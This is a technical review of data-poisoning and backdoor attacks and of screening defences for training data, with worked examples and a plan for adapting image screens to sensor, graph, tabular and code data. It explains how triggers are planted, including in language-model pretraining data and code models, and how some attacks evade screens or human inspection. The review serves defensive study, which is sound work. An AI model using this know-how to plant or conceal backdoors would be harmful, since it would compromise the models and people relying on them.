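# Transferring Data-Poisoning Defences from Images to Speech, Time Series, Graphs, Tables and Program Code

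## Poisoned training data and how a data pool is screened

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its owner did not intend. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt the filter that learned from them. Somebody also uploaded many near-copies of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so that classifiers would misjudge the whole family. The newest targets are coding agents, which are models that write and run programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned dataset can lead to an attacker's code running on someone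 else's machine.

Suppose a firm wants software that recognises road signs. It pays strangers for photographs labelled with the type of sign, such as "stop" or "speed limit". One contributor puts a small yellow sticker on some stop signs, photographs them, and labels the pictures "speed limit". The firm then trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) on everything it has received. In the doctored pictures, the sticker is the only feature that predicts the label, so the classifier learns to associate the sticker with "speed limit". It still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the firm's tests, because no test picture has a sticker on it. Anyone who later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign can make a car that uses the classifier misclassify the sign.

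*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes an attack of this kind that researchers built in 2017. In that first version, the attacker also trained the model. A second team showed the same year that an attacker could succeed just by contributing data, and with far fewer poisoned examples.

### Backdoors, triggers and labels

The planted behaviour is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. A trigger can be anything an attacker can apply to an input, such as a patch in the corner of an image, a faint picture blended over the whole image, a phrase in a sentence, or a block of program code that never runs. It may look the same on every sample or vary between samples. A backdoor may respond to the trigger on any input or only on inputs from a class that the attacker chose.

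Poisoning can have cruder aims, such as making a model worse at everything. The owner usually notices this because accuracy on ordinary data drops. A backdoor barely changes that accuracy, which is the main reason for examining the data itself.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. Attacks can also succeed at lower rates. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues put a simple patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the backdoor then worked on about 97% of triggered test images. For Narcissus, an attack that computes its trigger by optimisation, they needed only 0.05%, or 25 of the 50,000 images.

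The poisoning rate over the whole pool can also be low even when one class is heavily poisoned. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 training images each, so an attacker who alters 250 images of one class poisons 0.5% of the pool but half of that class. A screen that works class by class must then handle a 50% poisoning rate in that class.

In the road-sign example, the contributor gave false labels. This is dirty-label poisoning, and a careful human could catch it by looking. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the textual equivalent: a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so a harmless tweet keeps its correct label and an inspector finds nothing wrong with it. Such attacks typically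 need more poisoned samples, because the content of each sample already predicts its label and the model is less likely to learn the trigger.

Sometimes the attacker cannot control how the poisoned data is labelled. NIST's example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus software assigns the label. Researchers still test defences mostly against dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker mislabels the data, so the published results are less useful to anyone whose data contributors cannot control the labels.

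### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the usual definition for classifiers, which is simply the fraction of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Its companion metric, clean accuracy, measures the model's performance on unaltered inputs.

Researchers have more freedom in defining a successful attack when the model generates text. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, who poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data. The reported success rate is 92.7%, but the researchers drew 32 outputs for every test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. If the outputs are independent, a model that produces the command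 in about 8% of single runs would reach the same rate.

The other two measures describe the screen, a method that scores the items in a data pool (the collected training data, not yet vetted) and removes, relabels or down-weights the suspicious ones. The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that the screen flags. Papers also call this recall or the true positive rate, and Gao and colleagues call it "detection accuracy". The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the screen flags.

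Both rates can make a screen look better than it is, because clean samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. In a pool of 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, a screen with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% removes 475 poisoned samples and 2,475 clean ones. About five in six of the discarded samples are therefore clean. The screen also leaves 25 poisoned samples among the remaining 47,050, or about 0.05%, the rate at which Narcissus still works. A cruder trigger might well fail with so few samples, but the person running the screen does not know which kind is in the pool.

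A detection rate means little until someone trains a model on the screened data and measures the remaining attack success rate. Abad and colleagues did this for several published defences on CIFAR-100. Methods that filter outliers, including spectral signatures, often preserved clean accuracy, but the poisoned samples they missed kept the backdoor working.

### Who screens, and what they can see

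Gao and colleagues consider a data curator, a company such as Appen that gathers samples from many contributors and sells the collection to firms that train models. The curator has every sample and label, and can train its own network on the pool to see how the samples behave. It does not know whether anyone has poisoned the pool, at what rate, or with what trigger, and it does not control the models its customers will build.

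The person who screens the data may also be the one who trains the final model. In *TraceGuard* (2026), for instance, the defender collects captioned images for later training, screens them and drops whatever is flagged. The defender does not know which part of an image-caption pair an attacker might have changed. *TraceGuard* also assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the training pipeline and can craft poison that passes detection. Unlike a curator, a model trainer controls the actual training run, and some defences use this control to limit the influence of suspicious samples during training.

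Researchers disagree about whether a defender has any data known to be clean. Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean set a standard assumption in the literature. Gao and colleagues think a curator will often have none, and they count the need for one as a defect in most earlier screens. This is probably the first thing to settle when choosing a screen, since some methods cannot run without a clean set.

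Screening is one of three broad ways to detect a backdoor, and the other two suit people other than data curators. Model inspection examines a finished model without needing its training data. For each class, a well-known method called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. This helps someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger, but it is of little use to a curator, because every customer trains a different model and somebody would have to inspect each one.

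Run-time checks happen later still, when the model in use receives an input. STRIP mixes an incoming image with several harmless ones and checks how much the prediction changes. The prediction for a normal image varies across the mixtures, while a trigger tends to keep it the same. Gao and colleagues point out that such checks depend heavily on the properties of images. A classifier can still process a blend of two photographs, but there is no obvious way to blend two computer programs.

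Surveys classify these defences differently. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by stage: removing suspicious samples before training, limiting their effect during training, and examining or repairing the model afterwards. Using a similar scheme, Abad and colleagues put nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed after training and 33% during it, with less than 5% before it or spanning several stages. Those figures understate the amount of work on screening, because Abad and colleagues class spectral signatures as a defence during training. They do so because the defender has to train a network on the suspect pool before scoring the samples.

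Screening can check only the data a developer has. Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained and then train it further on their own examples. In the study that 凤凰网 reports, a backdoor from the first stage of training survived several later rounds on clean data, so even a perfect screen of that later data would not have detected it.

### What a screen measures

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs one batch of samples after another through the network and changes those numbers slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

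A network computes intermediate values, called activations, between input and output. A representation is the list of these values, usually from a late layer, that a trained network produces for one input. Inputs that the network processes similarly get similar lists, so each sample can be treated as a point in space, with stop signs gathered in one region and speed-limit signs in another. Screens generally compare these points rather than the raw inputs because, as Goldblum and colleagues explain, raw similarity means very little for complex data. For example, shifting a photograph by three pixels changes nearly every pixel value, though the picture looks the same to any viewer. The representation keeps the information the network uses to produce its output, which in a backdoored network includes the trigger.

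Training loss measures how badly the network's output fits a sample's label. For a classifier it is commonly −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all samples, but each sample has its own loss, and a defender can record how it falls from one pass through the data to the next. Poisoned samples often have unusual loss curves, which can help a defender identify them. Loss is also a practical measure because every network that learns from labels has one, whether the data are pictures, sound or text.

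Recurrent networks complicate screening. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a heart trace, one step at a time. At each step it combines the new item with a running summary of the earlier ones, called the hidden state, to produce an updated summary. It therefore has as many representations of an input as the input has steps, and someone has to choose which to screen.

A graph neural network works on linked items, called nodes, such as accounts in a payment system. It starts with a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly mixes in the lists of the node's neighbours. Altering one node can therefore also change the resulting lists, or representations, of clean nodes.

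### How much depends on images

Attacks spread beyond images early. A 2020 survey by Goldblum and colleagues already cited backdoors in text classifiers, graph classifiers, malware detectors, biometric systems and models of source code. Defences still focused on images. The first open problem the survey listed for defences was to test them outside image classification, to learn whether they had any real-world use and where they fell short.

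The gap had narrowed only somewhat by 2025. Abad and colleagues counted 140 defences that work on a single type of data and 20 that work on several. Images remained the most common type, though text had become more common since 2022. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Results carried over badly even from one set of images to another. When Abad and colleagues moved from these small collections to ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, only one of the defences they tested both stopped the attacks and left the model usable.

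There is a decent argument that image screens should transfer to other kinds of data. Gao and colleagues argue that methods for examining the training set generally avoid the limits that tie run-time checks to images. These screens analyse lists of activations or loss values, which need not come from pixels, so they can also run on tabular data. They may still fail to separate poisoned rows from clean ones. NIST cites an experiment in which spectral signatures and activation clustering, two of the best-known image screens, were ineffective against poisoned malware classifiers. That experiment used software files instead of pictures and also used clean-label poison, so it is unclear which change made the screens fail.

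The designer of a screen for image classifiers may never have had to think about what to score or which items to compare. Each picture is one item with one label, the network gives it one representation, and the classes provide ready-made groups for comparison. A one-hour recording with half a second of altered sound offers none of this. The designer must choose whether to score the whole hour or short windows of it, and scoring the whole hour may let the clean sound mask the trace of the poison. Which parts of a screen depend on images, and which would work as well on a recording, a payment network or a file of program code?

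## How the image screens work and what they assume

Most image screens look for samples that behave unusually in a network trained on the suspect dataset. They measure different quantities, and each assumes that poisoned samples stand out from clean ones in the quantity it measures.

### The direction of greatest variance

The usual baseline is spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. A trigger predicts the attacker's label by itself, so they expect training to strengthen whatever part of the representation responds to it. The poisoned samples in the target class then form a small group some distance from the clean ones, which stretches the class's cloud of points along one line. The screen looks for that line:

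1. Assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class.
2. Train a network on the whole pool.
3. For each class, collect the representations of all samples with that label and subtract their average from each. The centred representations form the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's top singular vector, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
5. Project each centred representation onto that direction and square the result. This is the sample's score.
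6. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the number assumed in step 1.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean samples scoring higher than the poisoned ones. It also means the screen removes more clean data, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose and removes the same number of samples from every class. If the defender assumes 500 poisoned samples, a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images loses 750, even if the attacker has not touched it. When Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the screen on unpoisoned data in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, it removed 15% of CIFAR-10 and 39% of GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs.

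In the original tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one CIFAR-10 class, each marked with a coloured pixel or a small X or L. The screen missed ten or fewer poisoned images in most of the runs they highlight. In the worst of those runs it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network still put only 2.0% of triggered images in the target class, against 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. The screen still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean data more varied.

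Later tests of the screen have had mixed results. In *SPECTRE* (2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack on a similar network. With 500 poisoned images, the screen cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate was 89% without the screen and 88% with it. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded at 250, so the outcome presumably depends on details of the trigger and the training run. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that the screen caught every image with a simple patch, but only 18% of those with a "Trojan" trigger, which an attacker computes from an existing network. It caught 1% for one of the attacks designed to evade such screens. The procedure has hardly changed since, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same steps for models of program code.

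### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a class has 100 samples, each represented by two numbers, x and y. Ninety samples are clean and centred on zero. The other ten are poisoned and centred 3 units along x. Both groups have a variance of 1 in each direction.

If a share ε of the class is centred a distance Δ from the rest, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two centres. Here ε = 0.1 and Δ = 3, so the variance along x is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 1.81, while the variance along y is still 1. The top singular vector therefore points along x, as the defender wants.

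The average of the whole class is at x = 0.3, so the poisoned samples lie 2.7 units from it on average. Their mean squared score is 1 + 2.7², or about 8.3. For clean samples it is 1 + 0.3², or about 1.1. The two groups still overlap. If the defender removes the 15 samples with the highest scores, about eight will be poisoned and seven clean.

If the poisoning rate falls to 1% and the clean samples' variance along y rises to 1.5, the variance along x falls to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 9, or about 1.09, so the top direction is now y. The poison is as far from the clean samples as before, but it has no shift along y, so its scores look like those of any other sample. In a class of 5,000 with 50 poisoned samples, the screen would remove 75 samples, and on average fewer than one of them would be poisoned.

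Tran and colleagues prove that the screen separates the groups well if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. The distance this guarantee requires grows as the poison gets rarer. With a variance of 1, it requires a Δ of about 7.7 at a 10% poisoning rate and 24.5 at 1%. The screen can work at smaller distances, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

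### Correcting for the spread of clean data

Hayase and colleagues found the same failure in real networks, where the clean data varied most in directions unrelated to the poison. Their screen, also called SPECTRE, first rescales the representations so that clean samples vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. In the second version of the example, whitening divides y by √1.5. The variance along y becomes 1 while the variance along x stays at 1.09, so x is the top direction again.

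The defender does not know which samples are clean, and whitening with the variances of the whole class would shrink x to 1 as well and erase the trace. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, a procedure that recovers the mean and covariance (the variances and correlations) of the majority even when a small share of the samples is corrupt. In a test with 125 poisoned images whose trigger was split into three different pixels, whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 37 of the poisoned images, while whitening with the robust covariance removed 123.

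Robust estimation needs a lot of data. Even an ordinary variance estimated from 100 samples has a typical error of about 0.14, which is larger than the difference between 1.09 and 1. With 5,000 samples the error is about 0.02. For a robust covariance in d dimensions, the number of samples needed grows roughly with d²/ε², and the CIFAR-10 network had 4,096 dimensions for 5,000 images per class. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the leading k directions before it estimates anything. Too small a k may leave out the poison's direction, while too large a k includes directions in which the clean data has too many extreme values for the estimator.

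No fixed k worked everywhere. With k = 100, the screen removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values of k and keep the one that gives the highest average outlier score after a trial removal. They choose the suspect class by the same rule, so only one class loses samples.

The score itself is a compromise. A defender could measure a whitened sample h by its squared distance from the centre, which treats all k directions equally, or by its squared projection onto the top direction. SPECTRE uses

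τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance, I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Setting α to 0 gives the distance (up to a constant), and a very large α gives the projection. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives more weight to the directions with unusually high variance without relying on one of them. A simpler option is to add up the projections onto several singular vectors.

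SPECTRE needs no trusted data, but the defender must still assume a poisoning rate. Against the single-pixel attack with 250 images, it cut the attack success rate to 0.1%. Qi and colleagues found that it caught at least 78% of the poison from each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, but none of the poison from four of the nine attacks they tried on the road signs. Because its results varied this much between two sets of photographs, it needs to be tested again on any new kind of data.

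### Two clusters in each class

Activation clustering uses the same representations to test whether a class splits into two groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to about ten dimensions, and run k-means on each class. K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups, here two, so that each point is as close as possible to the centre of its group.

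K-means always returns two groups, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues give three ways to do this. The most reliable is to train a new network without the suspect group, then use it to classify that group. A network that has never seen the trigger will classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. If the new network assigns more of the group's samples to one other class than to their own label, the group is probably poisoned. This method requires an extra training run for each suspect group.

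Two tests need less computation. One compares the sizes of the groups, because poison should form the smaller one. The other computes a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the points fall into two groups. Both can mislead. Some unpoisoned classes split 70 to 30, about the same as a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned. The silhouette score of that class was 0.09 both with and without the poison.

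The method needs no trusted data and, unlike most image screens, was tested on text from the start. Chen and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The screen separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. On handwritten digits, it separated poisoned from clean samples with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 59% for the same clustering on raw pixels.

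In all these tests, however, the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the class. In the two-dimensional example, with ten poisoned samples in 100, k-means cuts the class at about x = 0.75, and the smaller group contains nearly all the poison along with about 20 clean samples. With 1% poison and the wider spread along y, k-means cuts across y instead. Each half then gets about half the poison, and no later test of the groups can recover it. On real images from CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that activation clustering caught none of the poison from six of their eleven attacks.

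### How fast the network learns each sample

Loss-based isolation uses the loss during training instead of the finished network's representations. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. The average loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in every case, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data. Li and colleagues think this is hard for an attacker to avoid, because a trigger that the network learns slowly needs more poisoned samples to work.

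Removing the samples with the lowest loss works poorly. The network learns some poisoned samples slowly, even when it learns them quickly on average, and the loss on clean samples soon becomes just as low. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore keeps the loss on clean samples from falling too far. For the first 20 of 100 training passes, it replaces the usual loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where γ is 0.5. While a sample's loss is above 0.5, the network learns it normally. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean samples stays near 0.5, while the network learns poisoned samples so quickly that their loss falls below it.

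ABL then isolates the 1% of the pool with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the isolated samples so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8% with no trusted data. The highest remaining success rate was 30%, for an attack whose trigger combines features of ordinary images.

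Much of this success comes from the unlearning, which requires control over the final model. A data curator can use only the isolation step. If 10% of a pool is poisoned, the lowest-loss 1% can contain at most a tenth of the poison, so the detection rate cannot exceed 10%. When Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the pool, discarded it and retrained on the rest, a simple patch attack still succeeded 11% of the time. A very low poisoning rate, such as 0.5%, causes a different problem, because at least half of the isolated 1% is then clean.

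The assumption that poison is easy to learn can also be false. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tried to select clean CIFAR-10 images by taking those with the highest loss after five passes. When the poison consisted of images with false labels and no trigger, 69% of the images selected from the target class were clean, compared with 83% for a random selection. Such images are hard to learn, so their loss stays high. The selection was also worse than random against Narcissus, the optimised clean-label attack (82% clean against 90%).

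### Finding samples to trust

Zeng and colleagues looked for clean images because many defences need a trusted set to start from, and a nearly clean one may not be enough. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean images, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Human inspection does not reliably produce a clean set. The 48 professional labellers whom Zeng and colleagues hired to check poisoned collections missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attacker had altered both image and label, and more than 86% when the labels were correct.

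Meta-Sift, their own method, relies on a network trained only on clean data doing badly on poisoned data. It looks for the way of dividing the pool that makes this gap largest. Formally, it chooses a part B of the pool to maximise

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every sample z outside B,

where θ(B) is the network obtained by training on B, and L is its loss on a sample. B must contain the same number of samples from every class and at least half the pool.

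Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, because testing every possible division of the pool would take too long. A small second network computes the weight from the sample's loss. Training alternates between the main network, which learns from the weighted samples, and the small one, which adjusts the weights it assigns to increase the loss on the samples with the lowest weights. Several pairs of networks trained this way then score randomly perturbed copies of the pool, and the method keeps the samples with the highest combined weights in each class.

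Meta-Sift needs no trusted data, but it assumes that clean samples outnumber poisoned ones in the pool. Zeng and colleagues report that the samples it selected were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. It selects only a small trusted set and leaves most of the pool unclassified, so it is best seen as a first step for screens that need such a set.

### Training a network to separate the pool

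Qi and colleagues object to training a normal network and hoping that the poisoned samples stand out, because an attacker can prepare for normal training. Once the attacker has handed over the data, however, the defender can train on it in any way. The network can be inaccurate as long as it behaves differently on poisoned and clean samples.

Confusion training deliberately damages a network's ability to classify clean data. The network is first trained normally on the pool. Each further step trains it on one batch from the pool and one batch of trusted images with random wrong labels, and the wrongly labelled batch gets more weight. The wrong labels change every time, so the network cannot memorise them. It gradually loses the connection between, say, the shape of a deer and the label "deer". The trusted images contain no trigger, so the connection between the trigger and the target label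 remains. At the end, the screen flags the pool samples whose given labels the network still predicts. The method runs for several rounds and drops the highest-loss samples after each, which raises the concentration of poison for the next.

Confusion training needs between 250 and 2,000 trusted samples on CIFAR-10. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write in *ASSET* that it requires at least 2,000 labelled samples, but the description by Qi and colleagues, who developed the method, is more reliable here. They use unlabelled samples and label them with the backdoored network's predictions, which are still accurate on clean images. Pan and colleagues' stronger objection is that when a trigger closely resembles the real features of the target class, confusion training may scramble the trigger along with those features.

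ASSET, the method of Pan and colleagues, creates a difference between clean and poisoned samples with two opposing steps. A classifier's final layer produces one raw score per class. The first step makes these scores more equal on a batch of trusted samples, and the second makes them less equal on a batch from the pool. Clean samples in the pool resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects poisoned samples, so their scores end up far apart. Neither step needs labels, but when the pool is labelled, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss in the second step because it works faster.

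This basic version works poorly when poison is rare, because a typical batch contains hardly any. It also works poorly when the network learns the poison slowly, because long training lets it memorise the whole pool. ASSET therefore adds a small helper network that uses the outputs of an ordinary backdoored network to select the most suspicious samples in each batch. The second step then uses only those samples.

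ASSET does not require the defender to guess the poisoning rate. It sets aside the half of the pool with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags every sample that is extremely unlikely under that curve. This works as long as less than half the pool is poisoned. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 trusted, unlabelled samples in their tests.

They also argue that a perfect detector must exist in principle if poisoned samples never occur naturally in clean data. That condition is plausible for a checkerboard patch on a photograph, but much less so for a table row whose trigger is an ordinary age and postcode.

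### Whether the prediction survives a disturbance

STRIP, the run-time check that blends images, can also screen a pool. The defender trains a network on the pool and tests each training sample as if it were a new input. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) score each input by the entropy of the network's predictions for its blends. Entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to the same class for every blend, which a trigger tends to cause, and rises as the predictions spread out.

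STRIP uses a small set of trusted images for blending and for estimating normal entropy. In the original tests, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones.

STRIP works only if the trigger overrides everything else in the image and survives the blending. In tests by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it detected every image with a simple patch as the trigger, but only 14% of those whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the image. It detected fewer than 1% for two attacks designed to evade detection. For inputs that cannot be blended, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) changes the perturbation to suit each type of data and keeps the rest of the procedure.

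### What each method assumes

All eight methods score whole samples and treat them as independent. The proofs behind spectral signatures and SPECTRE explicitly require independent draws. Overlapping windows cut from one recording break this assumption, as do linked accounts in a payment network.

Labels matter almost as much, because most of the methods compare samples within a class. Pan and colleagues adapted several existing screens to unlabelled images by using representations from a network trained without labels. Each of these screens detected less than 26% of the poison, averaged over the attacks they tried. They also found that poisoned samples stand out less when the defender fine-tunes an existing network than when the defender trains one from scratch, so screens based on representations do much worse with fine-tuning.

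In the table, "yes" means the method, as published, depends on the assumption. "Data to spare" means the defender must be able to tolerate losing clean samples or must have many samples per class. The last column lists the trusted data each method needs.

| Method | Whole, independent samples | Discrete labels | Fixed-length vectors | Known poisoning rate | Poison learned faster | Meaningful way to perturb inputs | Data to spare | Trusted clean data |
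|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, an upper limit | No | No | Yes, in every class | None |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the size test | No | No | Yes, a wrong verdict can cost half a class | None |
| SPECTRE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, thousands per class | None |
| ABL | Yes | Yes | No | Only that it exceeds the isolated share | Yes | No | Little, about 1% of the pool | None |
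| Meta-Sift | Yes | Yes | No | Only that it is below half | No | Yes, small random changes | No, it selects a small subset | None |
| ASSET | Yes | No | Yes, for the helper network | Only that it is below half | No | No | Little | 1,000 samples in tests, unlabelled |
| Confusion training | Yes | Yes | Only to find the target class | Only that it is below half | No, but the trigger must survive the confusion | No | Little | 250 to 2,000 samples, labels optional |
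| STRIP | Yes | Yes | No, but inputs must blend | No | No | Yes | Little, at a false positive rate the defender sets | A small set |

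## Adapting a screen to another data type, step by step

Adapting a screen involves five decisions: what counts as one item, which numbers describe it, what to compare it with, how to score it, and what to do with the items that score badly. Each decision limits the next, so it helps to take them in this order. Suppose a city forecasts traffic from 100 roadside sensors, each sending a reading every five minutes. Each training example contains two consecutive hours of readings from all the sensors, and the model learns to predict the second hour from the first. An attacker who controls 30 of the sensors can plant a pattern in their readings and follow it with a fake traffic jam.

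### The screening unit

The obvious unit to screen is the whole training example, here two hours of readings from all 100 sensors. Each example has one representation and one loss, so existing code runs almost unchanged, and the defender can simply delete flagged examples. The defender can instead score parts of an example, such as one sensor's readings, one function in a file, or a few linked nodes in a graph.

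Smaller units suit attacks that alter only part of each example. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences to forecasting. They attribute many of the failures to signal dilution, which happens when the untouched channels (one channel is one sensor's readings) dominate the score of the whole example. But a unit can also be too small. If a trigger combines an ordinary age with an ordinary postcode, every cell looks normal, and only the row as a whole is unusual.

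A defender can test the choice of unit by planting harmless poison in a copy of the pool and varying how much of each example it covers. If the detection rate drops sharply as the poison covers less of each example, the unit is probably too large. If the screen finds single altered parts but misses triggers that combine several, the unit is too small.

### How averaging hides the poison

Suppose a unit has C parts. On clean data, each part's score has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the scores of any two parts have correlation ρ. The attacker shifts the scores of a fraction p of the parts by δ, all in the same direction. The unit's score is the average of its parts' scores.

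The average moves by pδ. Its variance is the sum of C variances and C(C − 1) covariances, divided by C²:

[Cσ² + C(C − 1)ρσ²] / C² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/C)

The noise in the average therefore has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/C), and the poisoned unit lies pδ / (σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/C)) standard deviations from the mean.

For the traffic data, let C = 100, p = 0.3, ρ = 0.8 and δ = 5σ. A single altered sensor shifts by 5 standard deviations. The average over all sensors shifts by 1.5σ against noise of about 0.9σ, which is only about 1.7 of its own standard deviations. If the sensors were independent (ρ = 0), the noise would be 0.1σ and the shift would be 15 standard deviations. Correlation weakens the signal because noise that all the sensors share does not cancel in an average. More sensors would hardly help, since the noise cannot fall below σ√ρ. With these values of C and p, the average shows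 the alteration more clearly than a single altered sensor does only if ρ is below about 0.08.

If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold on the average that flags 1% of clean examples catches about 26% of the poisoned ones. Flagging an example when any one sensor exceeds 3.72σ would catch at least 90% of the poisoned examples, and would still flag at most 1% of the clean ones.

Correlated noise weakens a screen only if the screen ignores the correlations. Hall and Jin (2009), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that independent noise is the hardest case for a test that makes full use of the correlations. Correlated noise varies less from one place to the next, so it is easier to identify and remove. In the example, the defender can subtract the average of all 100 sensors from each one. An altered sensor then stands out by 3.5σ against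 noise of about 0.445σ, or nearly 8 standard deviations. The subtraction also shifts the untouched sensors 1.5σ in the opposite direction. Subtracting the median instead mostly avoids this, as long as the attacker controls well under half the sensors. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), a review, notes that the correlations must be known or accurately estimated. A defender may have to estimate them from a poisoned pool.

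The formula assumes that all sensors are equally correlated and that all shifts are in the same direction. In practice, sensors on the same road are more correlated than sensors on opposite sides of a city, and shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the average would change even less. A trained network may also weight its inputs unequally, and if it amplifies the trigger, as Tran and colleagues expect, that would offset some of the dilution.

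### The numbers that describe each unit

Screens usually use a representation from a network trained on the suspect pool. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows when this goes wrong, using FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

One test counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random poisoned sample higher than a random clean one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In an attack that labelled dogs as cats, the test's AUROC was 0.546 on the poisoned network's representations and 0.967 on those of DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. The same type of network trained on clean labels gave 0.995, so the false labels caused the low score,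 not the architecture. Training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats, where their neighbours had the same label.

Activation clustering showed the opposite pattern. Within the target class it scored 0.903 on the poisoned network and 0.122 on DINOv2. It ignores labels within the class and relies on a cluster that forms because the network has learned the trigger, which DINOv2 never did. So a screen that checks whether labels fit their inputs should use representations from a model that never learned those labels, while a screen that looks for traces of the trigger needs a network that has learned it. These results come from one attack on one set of photographs, but the reasoning should apply to other data types. For some of them, such as traffic sensor readings, the harder problem may be finding a good outside model.

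Many networks also produce several representations of the same input. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) compared the encoder's output, which summarises the whole program, with the context vectors the network computes for each word it produces. The encoder's output worked well for a recurrent network but badly for a network whose encoder averages many separate pieces of the program. The context vectors worked much better for that second network. The best representation can therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

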